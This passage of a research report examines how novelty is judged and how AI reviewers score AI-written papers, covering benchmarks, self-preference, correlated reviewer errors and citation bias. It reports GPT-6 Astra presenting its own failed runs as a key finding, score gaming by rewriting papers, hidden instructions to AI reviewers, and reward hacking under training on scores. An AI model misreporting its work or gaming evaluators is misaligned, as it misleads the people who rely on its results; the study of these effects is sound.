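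The evaluators scored impact, so they may have recognised that a proposal was new but doubted that it would work. It is often hard to tell how much novelty counted in a funding decision. In *Inside the Funding Process*, Kolarz and Machado (2025) describe this difficulty in their evaluation of an Austrian grant programme, where reviewers had to weigh several criteria at once.

### Journals accepted novel papers more often

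*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite pattern at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including *Cell*. The study analysed about 27,000 manuscripts and, like Uzzi and colleagues, measured novelty by unusual pairings of journals in the reference list. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

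Editors were responsible for most of the difference. They sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and 18.1 points more often at *Cell*. Reviewers' recommendations varied little with novelty, and reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. But conventional references helped more than novelty did, giving papers that relied mostly on them an advantage of 19.9 points over the least conventional papers. Papers that combined a conventional base with some unusual pairings generally did best.

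Teplitskiy and colleagues took the reference lists from published versions, so they had to leave out rejected papers that they could not trace to another journal, including about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. If the missing papers were unusually novel and were never published, the true preference for novelty would be smaller than they estimated.

The two studies can both be right, because grant evaluators judge plans and journal reviewers judge results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which an idea can change people's minds only if they doubted it at first. A grant applicant has no results to overcome that doubt, but the author of a finished paper does. Unbiased evaluators could therefore reject novel proposals and accept novel papers. The difference matters for AI-produced work because in many studies, judges rate AI-written ideas that nobody has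 tried.

### LLM judges preferred questions written by LLMs

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested whether LLMs and experts agree about the novelty of research questions. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent, well-cited computer science papers. They used LLMs to reconstruct these questions from each paper's contributions and the earlier research behind it. Six LLMs then read that earlier research and wrote five questions of their own for each paper. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

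GPT-5.5 wrote the questions that the judges liked best. When they scored each question separately, both judges rated its best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When they saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49.1%. Two human experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing who had written which question:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
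|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs and the LLM judges on 52%, but an expert and an LLM judge agreed on only 22–40%.

The LLM judges' preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat one question from the authors. If all six questions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, one of GPT-5.5's would come top five times in six (83%), almost the same as Gemini's 82%. The experts compared only one question of each kind, so this doesn't explain their preference for the authors' questions. But only the first expert's preference was clear, at 39 pairs to 7. The second expert's 28 to 19 split could easily be due to chance.

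The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and tied too closely to the papers it had read. To test this, Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the LLM judges to rate how far each question depended on a single earlier paper, dataset or measure, again from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even the broadest of GPT-5.5's five averaged 1.17. One judge rated the authors' question as broader in 82% of the 50 pairs, and the other did so in 90%. The LLMs could therefore detect narrowness when asked about it, but they did not count it against a question's novelty.

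A new prompt made Gemini's questions broader but lowered their novelty scores. Experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and 56% of pairs. The experts' choices matched the LLMs' narrowness ratings only 42–50% of the time, compared with up to 76% before the new prompt, so narrowness explains at most part of what the experts disliked.

### Similar arguments, different scores

RINoBench gives an LLM a summary of an idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, so the model doesn't have to search for earlier research. The model then scores the idea's novelty from 1 to 5 and justifies the score. Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 ideas.

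The models used many of the same arguments as human reviewers. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new, and it invented very little. Its scores were much less accurate. Schopf and Färber measured accuracy with F1, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular score with how many of the ideas deserving that score it finds. GPT-5 had the highest average across the five scores, at only 17.2 out of 100. The models mostly gave 3s and 4s, and none identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had considered not novel at all.

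GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.93 points, a difference Schopf and Färber describe as relatively low. But given how the human scores were distributed, a program that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86 points.

The arguments may match better than the scores partly because the LLMs wrote so many arguments. GPT-5 made more than one extra point about known work for every point in the human justification. A judge that lists everything will probably mention the decisive objection but may give it no more weight than the rest. LLM reviewers made a similar mistake when they accepted fabricated papers that they had flagged.

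The human reviewers had read the whole paper, while the models saw only a summary, so some of the difference between their scores may not be error. The human scores may themselves be wrong, a limitation that *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) also acknowledges for reviewers' scores of grant applications. The models in RINoBench date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

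*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that LLMs have a limited understanding of novelty, based on 1,684 papers from a language-processing conference. However, each model received only the authors' description of what is new, taken from the introduction. The test can show whether a model responds to that description as reviewers did, but not whether it could find an earlier paper that contradicts it.

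### AI ideas before and after the experiments

Human experts can also overrate AI-written ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up the same group's 2024 study, in which experts who didn't know the source of each idea rated those from an LLM agent as significantly more novel than those from human researchers. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the ideas were about language processing.

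The agent's ideas were also very repetitive. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that the agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after software removed near-duplicates. When Gupta and Pruthi ran the same system with 500 ideas per topic, 138 remained. Generating eight times as many ideas produced only about 45% more distinct ones. An expert who reads one of these ideas may reasonably find it new and miss the repetition that someone reading hundreds would notice.

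For the follow-up, Si and colleagues paid 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. All scores are out of 10:

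| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, none of the final differences was statistically significant when each project counted once. The follow-up therefore found no remaining advantage for the AI ideas, but it did not show that they were worse.

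Effectiveness scores can be expected to change once results are available. It is more surprising that novelty scores fell by a full point, because the researchers had not changed the method. Reviewers of the original proposals may have rated ideas as more novel because they seemed promising. Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors when judging a finished project, and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed. For most criteria, an idea's score before the experiments only weakly predicted its score afterwards.

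In Gross and Bergstrom's model, results help novel work by persuading people who doubted it, but in this experiment they hurt the AI ideas. This may be because researchers usually send journals the projects that worked, while the experiment included projects whether or not they succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the final scores are little evidence of the quality of ideas from current models.

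### Thirteen experts look for the source

Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written documents contained plagiarism and to search for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from the system in the 2024 study, four proposals that its creators had published as examples, and ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist.

The experts scored each document's overlap with earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. For every document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

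After these checks, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a score of 4 or 5. With the cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached included, the total was 18 (36%). The 12 confirmed cases included two of the four published examples and three of the ten papers from The AI Scientist.

One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how uncertain an LLM is about its answers. Each part of its method matched part of an existing paper, but with new terms. For example, the existing paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". That paper's authors confirmed the match, which the reviewers in the 2024 study had missed.

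Experts who expect plagiarism may see it too readily, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. The study included no proposals written by people, so it doesn't show whether LLMs borrow more than human researchers do.

### How the instruction changes the verdict

Two groups of experts judged proposals from the same system. Those asked to rate novelty and feasibility found the proposals unusually original, while those asked to search for sources found that many were close to existing work. A reviewer can score novelty from memory, without searching the literature. But the two studies used different experts and mostly different proposals, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their findings came from the instructions. A better test would randomly assign experts to one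 of the two instructions and include human-written proposals.

RQ-Bench provides a closer comparison because the same LLM judges assessed the same 50 pairs in two ways. When Gemini judged which question was less obvious, it agreed with the first expert's choice on 22% of the pairs. When it judged which question depended less on a single source, its answers matched that expert's choices about obviousness on 72%. For the second expert, agreement rose only from 40% to 46%. A specific question can therefore bring an LLM's judgments closer to an expert's, though not for every expert. Review forms could similarly ask for the closest earlier paper and how the new one differs from it, as well as a novelty score.

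### Overlap, importance and influence

Software should be most useful for finding overlap, since whether an earlier paper contains the same idea is largely a matter of fact. Gupta and Pruthi tested this by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then measured how often two LLMs could detect the copying:

| What the LLM could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
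| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The LLMs usually recognised a copy when they had both texts, so the harder part was finding the source. On a sample of 36 proposals, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin found no sources. The search-based check built into the 2024 study's system removed only about 1% of proposals.

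Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag an original idea. The models are also old, and each could make only five rounds of searches. A current research agent that searches for hours may find far more. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that an idea is new. For now, it is safest for software to suggest possible sources and for a specialist to compare them with the new work.

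Only an expert in the field can judge whether a difference from earlier work matters. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that LLM reviews focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. The follow-up by Si and colleagues shows that experts judge more reliably when they have results to examine. Experts may still reject some valuable work because it is unfamiliar.

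Even an expert who has read a finished paper cannot know how other researchers will use it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers often take longer to gain recognition and are less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. The extra citations that novel papers receive come from other fields, not their own. Early citation counts could therefore undervalue the most novel AI-produced papers.

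## What happens when AI reviewers score AI-written papers?

An LLM that reviews another LLM's paper may favour writing like its own, miss mistakes that LLMs tend to make, or reward an author that has adapted to what it scores highly. Any of these can raise the scores of AI-produced papers, but they need different remedies. A conference could reduce favouritism by choosing a reviewer model from a different developer, but that would do little about mistakes that LLMs in general miss.

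### A simulated conference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output like it, above equally good work. It is hard to measure because a model may score its own work higher when that work is in fact better.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and 100 that a research agent wrote from the same keywords. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea and planned experiments, but predicted their results instead of running them. The LLM DeepSeek-R1 played the reviewers and the area chair, and the simulation accepted every paper whose average score was at least 6 out of 10.

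| | Human-written papers | LLM-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Scored higher than the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The average scores differed by less than a third of a point, but the acceptance rates differed widely because so many papers scored close to 6.

People then compared 15 of the pairs and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. These percentages match 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also chose the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, where the LLM reviewer was most likely to have overrated the LLM-written paper. The comparison therefore shows that people overall didn't prefer the LLM-written papers in the pairs where the LLM reviewer's scores favoured them most, but it doesn't show that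 people generally prefer human-written papers.

DeepSeek models wrote the papers, but reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 favoured them too. This suggests that AI reviewers favour AI-written text in general more than their own model's work in particular. To test the effect of style, Li and colleagues had an LLM rephrase human-written papers while keeping their content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the original gap between human-written and LLM-written papers.

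The invented results may also have raised the 78% acceptance rate, so self-preference may explain only part of it. The agent could predict whatever numbers suited its paper, and LLM reviewers have accepted many fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements.

### Real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text an LLM had generated, and called a paper or review LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were:

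| | Other reviews | LLM-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both LLM-assisted papers and other papers, but the increase seemed to be 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for subject area barely changed this difference.

The extra leniency of LLM-assisted reviews toward LLM-assisted papers mostly disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among the 10,945 papers that had both LLM-assisted and other reviews, the LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than the other reviews did, and scored other papers 0.24 points higher. The 0.10-point difference could be due to chance. The regression also showed no statistically significant extra leniency for accepted papers.

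They attribute the original pattern to LLM-assisted reviews being lenient toward weak papers. These reviews scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews, but scored strong papers about the same. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest papers and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from the leniency. For example, suppose 60% of LLM-assisted papers and 30% of other papers were weak. If reviewers added half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, LLM-assisted papers would gain 0.30 points on average and other papers 0.15. The reviewers would appear to favour LLM-assisted papers even though they treated papers of equal quality alike.

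The same thing happened with reviews that GPT-4o wrote without human help. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, so its scores exceeded human scores most for weak papers. On a sample drawn from all ICLR 2025 submissions, it seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers by 0.63 points. On samples of only or mostly accepted papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the difference was close to zero.

A small bias could still exist. One regression found about half a point of extra leniency for papers of middling quality. Comparing reviews of the same paper did not confirm this, but each of the two middle groups contained only about 65 LLM-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

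### Why both results can hold

Leniency can't fully explain the result of the simulated conference. A lenient reviewer narrows the gap in scores between weak and strong papers but doesn't rank the weak ones higher. If the LLM-written papers were no better than the human ones, something else must have raised their scores, and style and invented results are the most likely causes.

Both causes should matter less at real conferences. An LLM-assisted paper usually reports a person's own research, and the LLM may have helped with only part of the text. The reviewer is also a person, who can ignore the LLM's suggestions. Sharma and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people reviewing with an LLM's help show little or no special favour to LLM-assisted papers. They did not test LLMs reviewing papers that research agents produced from start to finish.

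More recent evidence suggests the preference persists in current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that the research group Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own work. The models preferred their own output to better human work. Leniency can't explain this, because a lenient judge would still put the better work first. But the tasks were not whole papers, and a model that prefers its own output may not prefer another model's.

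Stronger models may not be fairer judges. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it.

A better experiment would have several models write papers, then have every model and a group of human experts score all of them. A model shows self-preference in the narrow sense if it rates its own papers higher than other models do, after allowing for how generous it is generally. If all the models rate AI-written papers higher than the experts do, they share a preference for AI writing, and choosing a reviewer from another developer won't help.

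### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because different people notice different things. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews differ from one another as human reviews do. They used software to represent each review as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and wording, and compared these lists. A similarity of 1 means the software detects no difference between two reviews.

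Among the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, fully AI-written reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small, perhaps because the AI-written reviews came from different models and prompts.

The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues generated their own reviews of 60 ICLR papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The gap widened, relative to the spread of the scores, when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

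The models also repeated themselves from paper to paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A person who reviewed 60 papers would probably repeat some phrases too, but a conference that gives every paper to one model in effect has only one reviewer.

Scores give some indication of whether reviewers make the same mistakes, which similar wording doesn't prove. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 between two human reviewers and 0.15 between a model and a human.

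These figures allow a rough estimate of how far the models' errors overlap. If human scores are again a paper's standing plus independent noise, a model's correlation with that standing is 0.15/√0.14, or about 0.40. If the models agreed only because both partly tracked a paper's standing, their scores would correlate at 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The correlation between their errors is therefore about (0.49 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.4. This estimate uses only 60 papers and counts any departure from human opinion as an error, even where the models may be right.

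If n reviewers have errors of typical size 1, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the typical error of their average score is:

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The average is then as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of three reviewers' average | Independent reviewers that three are worth | Independent reviewers that any number are worth |
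|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 3 | No limit |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 1.67 | At most 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.15 | At most 1.25 |

With errors correlated at 0.4, a thousand AI reviewers would be no more useful than two or three independent ones. Errors are probably even more correlated across repeated reviews by a single model. If the correlation were 0.8 across the Automated Reviewer's five reviews, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviews.

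Shared blind spots are worse when the aim is to catch a serious flaw. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of flaws get past all three (0.3³). Now suppose the reviewers are LLMs, 20% of flaws are of a kind no LLM notices, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 20% of flaws get past all three.

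People also share biases. Grant evaluators, for example, penalized the most novel proposals. But Baumann and colleagues argue that because human reviewers have different expertise, their errors are more varied and partly cancel out. By the same reasoning, an AI review can be worth more alongside two human reviews than alongside two other AI reviews, because its errors probably overlap less with those of human reviewers. That benefit shrinks if the human reviewers read the AI review first and defer to it.

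An LLM's confidence doesn't show when it is wrong. In tests by Akella and colleagues, the models' average confidence stayed between 8 and 9 out of 10 no matter how far their scores were from human scores.

Area chairs are supposed to catch mistakes that the reviewers share, but many of them use LLMs too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM use in 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. Given the same scores and subject area, a paper with an LLM-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But the area chairs don't seem to have simply adopted an LLM's verdict. When GPT-4o wrote its own meta-reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107.

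### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper and an AI review of it, then asked the LLM to rewrite the paper. It ran no new experiments, nobody checked its changes, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

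In Huang's model of ICLR decisions, an extra point on a paper's average score multiplies its odds of acceptance by about 29. If one of a paper's four reviewers were an AI, a gain of 0.45 points from that reviewer would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 59%. If all four were AIs, the same gain from each would raise it to about 82%. These estimates assume that area chairs treat AI scores like human ones.

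Some of the higher scores might be deserved, because a rewrite can make a paper clearer. People did not score the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't rule this out. However, most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support.

GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But only GPT models rewrote the papers, so the difference could also arise because GPT reviewers respond more to any rewrite. Having Claude rewrite the papers as well would separate the two explanations.

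Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. If many authors rewrote their papers for the same reviewers, scientific writing would become more uniform, and papers that presented an idea in an unusual but good way might receive lower scores.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more carefully. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a confident style and again in a cautious style, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed both versions. Each model scored the confident version higher 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as it scored the cautious version higher. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favored the confident version for 40% of papers and the cautious version for 6%. With an acceptance cutoff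 of 4.5, it would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%.

Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were also further from normal writing, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. A reader might reasonably take so much hedging as a sign that the authors doubted their results. Even so, an AI reviewer that marks down hedging gives authors a reason to sound more certain than their evidence allows.

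Other stylistic changes mattered much less. In the same study, versions with features typical of native and non-native English received nearly identical average scores, and none of the six models significantly preferred either in statistical tests. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style, all three clearly favoured the native version, so the test could detect such a bias.

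The two studies seem to conflict because the rewrites that gained 0.45 points contained more hedging words than the originals. But the rewriting model was given a review of each paper, so the rewrites may have gained more by answering the reviewer's complaints than they lost by hedging. Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

### When the score becomes a target

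Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. An AI reviewer's score depends partly on the quality of the research and partly on wording, confidence and polish. While authors ignore the AI reviewer, those other features may do little harm, and they may even correlate with quality if careful researchers also write well. Once the score affects acceptance, authors have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, and an automatic rewrite for 25 cents is easier than running better experiments, which can take weeks.

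A research system can optimize for a score more thoroughly than a person can, for example by writing twenty drafts and submitting the one its reviewer scores highest. The best of twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate with quality at 0.4, as in the rough estimate above, the chosen draft will be only 0.4 × 1.87 = 0.75 standard deviations above average in quality, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of 2.5.

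The real gain could be smaller, because a correlation of 0.4 describes papers by many authors, and twenty drafts from one agent may differ mostly in wording. If the correlation between score and quality were 0.1 among these drafts, choosing the highest-scoring one would improve quality by only 0.19 standard deviations, while the score would rise as much as before.

In a simulation by Li and colleagues, an LLM used the reviews to revise rejected papers and resubmitted each one until the reviewer accepted it, up to five times. The first revision raised the average score of the 22 rejected LLM-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09. After two revisions, the reviewer had accepted all 22.

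People then checked whether the revisions had fixed the 230 problems that the reviews raised. No change to the text could have helped with 56 of them, for example because they needed new experiments. The revisions improved 81 of the other 174. The reviewer ended up accepting every paper, even though people found that the revisions had improved only about 35% of the 230 problems.

Some of the higher scores would probably have appeared without any revision. The simulation resubmitted only papers with low scores, and some of those scores were low by chance. A paper with a 30% chance of passing each time has an 83% chance of passing at least once if it is submitted five times unchanged. To measure the effect of revising, the experiment would also have needed to resubmit some papers unchanged.

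Training a model on reviewer scores would go further than using them to choose or revise drafts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reviewer marks down caution, the model will learn to write confidently even when a paper's results are doubtful. Training can also exploit weaknesses in the reviewer that nobody knew about, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, regardless of the reason. Li and colleagues did not train their agent on the scores, so their results don't measure how strong this effect would be.

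The AI reviewer in the simulation had at least one weakness that training could exploit. It gave human-written papers lower scores when their abstracts contained more words about matters such as risk, bias and limitations. A model trained on these scores could learn to leave such warnings out. After five revisions, the reviewer still rejected 5% of the human-written papers. Human reviewers had given these papers middling scores when they were real submissions, and ICLR had accepted one of them.

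The developers of a research system could limit these effects by basing part of the reward on checks that a paper's wording cannot influence, such as whether an independent rerun of the code reproduces the reported numbers. They could also regularly update the reviewer with new human judgements. A different reviewer from the one that provided the reward should measure the final result, ideally one that isn't a closely related model, because similar reviewers are likely to have the same weaknesses.

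### Progress measured by an AI reviewer

If the developers of a research agent measure its progress with an AI reviewer, higher scores may reflect better research or writing that better suits the reviewer. Lu and colleagues reported that the Automated Reviewer gave papers by The AI Scientist higher scores when a newer model did the research. Newer models are better at some research tasks, such as getting published code to run. But their writing may also suit AI reviewers better, and the scores alone can't show how much each change contributed.

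Several outside checks would give different results in the two cases:

| Check | If the research is better | If only the appeal to the reviewer is greater |
|---|---|---|
| Experts score a random sample of old and new papers without knowing which are new | Their scores rise too | Their scores stay about the same |
| One model rewrites old and new papers in the same style before the AI reviewer scores them | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |
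| Independent researchers repeat the experiments on new data | More of the results hold | About as many hold as before |
| The AI reviewer scores flawed papers written in the old and new styles | It rejects both equally often | It accepts more of those in the new style |

The experts need a random sample because the papers with the highest AI scores are also those the AI reviewer is most likely to have overrated. They also need the code and logs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment on other models that Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6 Astra limited the models' output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only its write-up could easily have believed this.

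The experts should examine the work itself as well as its presentation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was badly formed and had no surface textures. The Center also built an AI judge that opens the files as a client would, and calibrated it on earlier models. It concluded that human judges are still necessary.

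Blind scoring by experts would take little work compared with running a conference. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, individual human scores had a standard deviation of about 1.74 points, and two reviewers' scores of the same paper correlated at only 0.18 in 2026. With that much noise, three reviews each of about 90 old and 90 new papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point improvement. That is about 540 reviews, less than 1% of the number written for ICLR 2026.

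## Can citations measure the worth of AI-produced research?

The developers of a research agent can raise an AI reviewer's score by changing how papers are written, but getting other researchers to use those papers is harder. Citation counts record some of that use, because some authors cite a paper when they have relied on its method or data. Others cite it because readers will expect to see it, or because they know the people who wrote it.

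In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues used an LLM to classify about 64,000 citing sentences from language-processing papers published in 2025. About 60% of the sentences merely mentioned the earlier work, 21% drew support from it, and 19% contrasted with it, for example by naming a rival method that the new paper beats. A citation count includes all three kinds. Among citations whose authors the team could place in a co-author network, 7–10% went to the citing authors or their direct collaborators. Reference lists written by people also regularly include works outside the paper's topic, such as foundational papers and software, according to *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026).

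Citation counts also miss some kinds of use. An engineer or doctor who applies a result without publishing anything leaves no citation. A clear negative result may save many groups from a dead end but receive few citations, because those groups then don't write papers on the topic.

### Many readers against three reviewers

A misleading paper may still pass peer review more easily than it gathers citations. Reviewers usually read a manuscript without running its code. Researchers who build on a paper have to get its method working, and they lose their own time if it fails. There may also be hundreds of them. If readers' errors are independent, averaging 100 judgements cuts the typical error to 10% of a single reader's, while averaging three reviewers' judgements cuts it to 58%.

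The advantage depends on the readers being independent. If their errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they all heard about the paper from the same sources, 100 readers provide only about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones. It also depends on readers having tested the work, but most citing authors only mention it.

### The Matthew effect

Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that whoever has will be given more. In one example, a famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for a discovery both made independently. Derek de Solla Price described a related process in 1976, showing that papers with many citations tend to attract more, as Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. In its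 simplest form, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has.

Suppose two equally good papers on the same topic start with no citations, and each new author cites one of them. To give uncited papers a chance, we add one to each count:

Chance of the next citation = (paper's citations + 1) / (both papers' citations + 2)

The two papers are equally likely to get the first citation. The one that gets it has a 2/3 chance of getting the second, and if it does, a 3/4 chance of getting the third. After 100 citations, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so the chance that one paper has at least 75 is slightly better than even. If every author had chosen by tossing a coin instead, the chance of such an uneven split would be less than one in a million. The paper that gets the first citation ends up with 67 on average.

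Better papers probably get more of the early citations, but one paper can still get three times as many citations as another that is equally good.

### Why counts arrive late

Before a paper gains a citation, someone has to read it, do further research and publish the results. Uzzi and colleagues waited eight years before deciding which papers were hits. A developer who waited that long to evaluate a research agent would get the result years after people had stopped using the agent.

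Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in 2017 that novel papers tend to take the longest to gather citations. They examined research articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper had paired, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. But highly novel papers were more likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more, which made novel work riskier. They typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of a journal's average citations, than expected.

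### Models cite work that is already famous

When authors let an LLM choose references, famous papers gain even more citations. Algaba and colleagues took 166 machine learning papers, hid which works their introductions cited, and asked GPT-4 to suggest references from memory. The suggested papers that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. Differences in publication year, title length, number of authors and venue did not explain the gap.

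A larger test covered 10,000 papers from many fields. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, found that about 43% of the references GPT-4o suggested matched a real publication. Of these, about 90% were in the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references. One possible reason is that the model can correctly name only famous papers. To allow for this, the team compared the matched suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references, and the gap remained.

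If people gave 28% of their references to the top 1% of papers and models gave 60%, those papers would receive about 44% of all references in a literature where models chose half. This is only an illustration, since GPT-4o is an old model and had no search tool.

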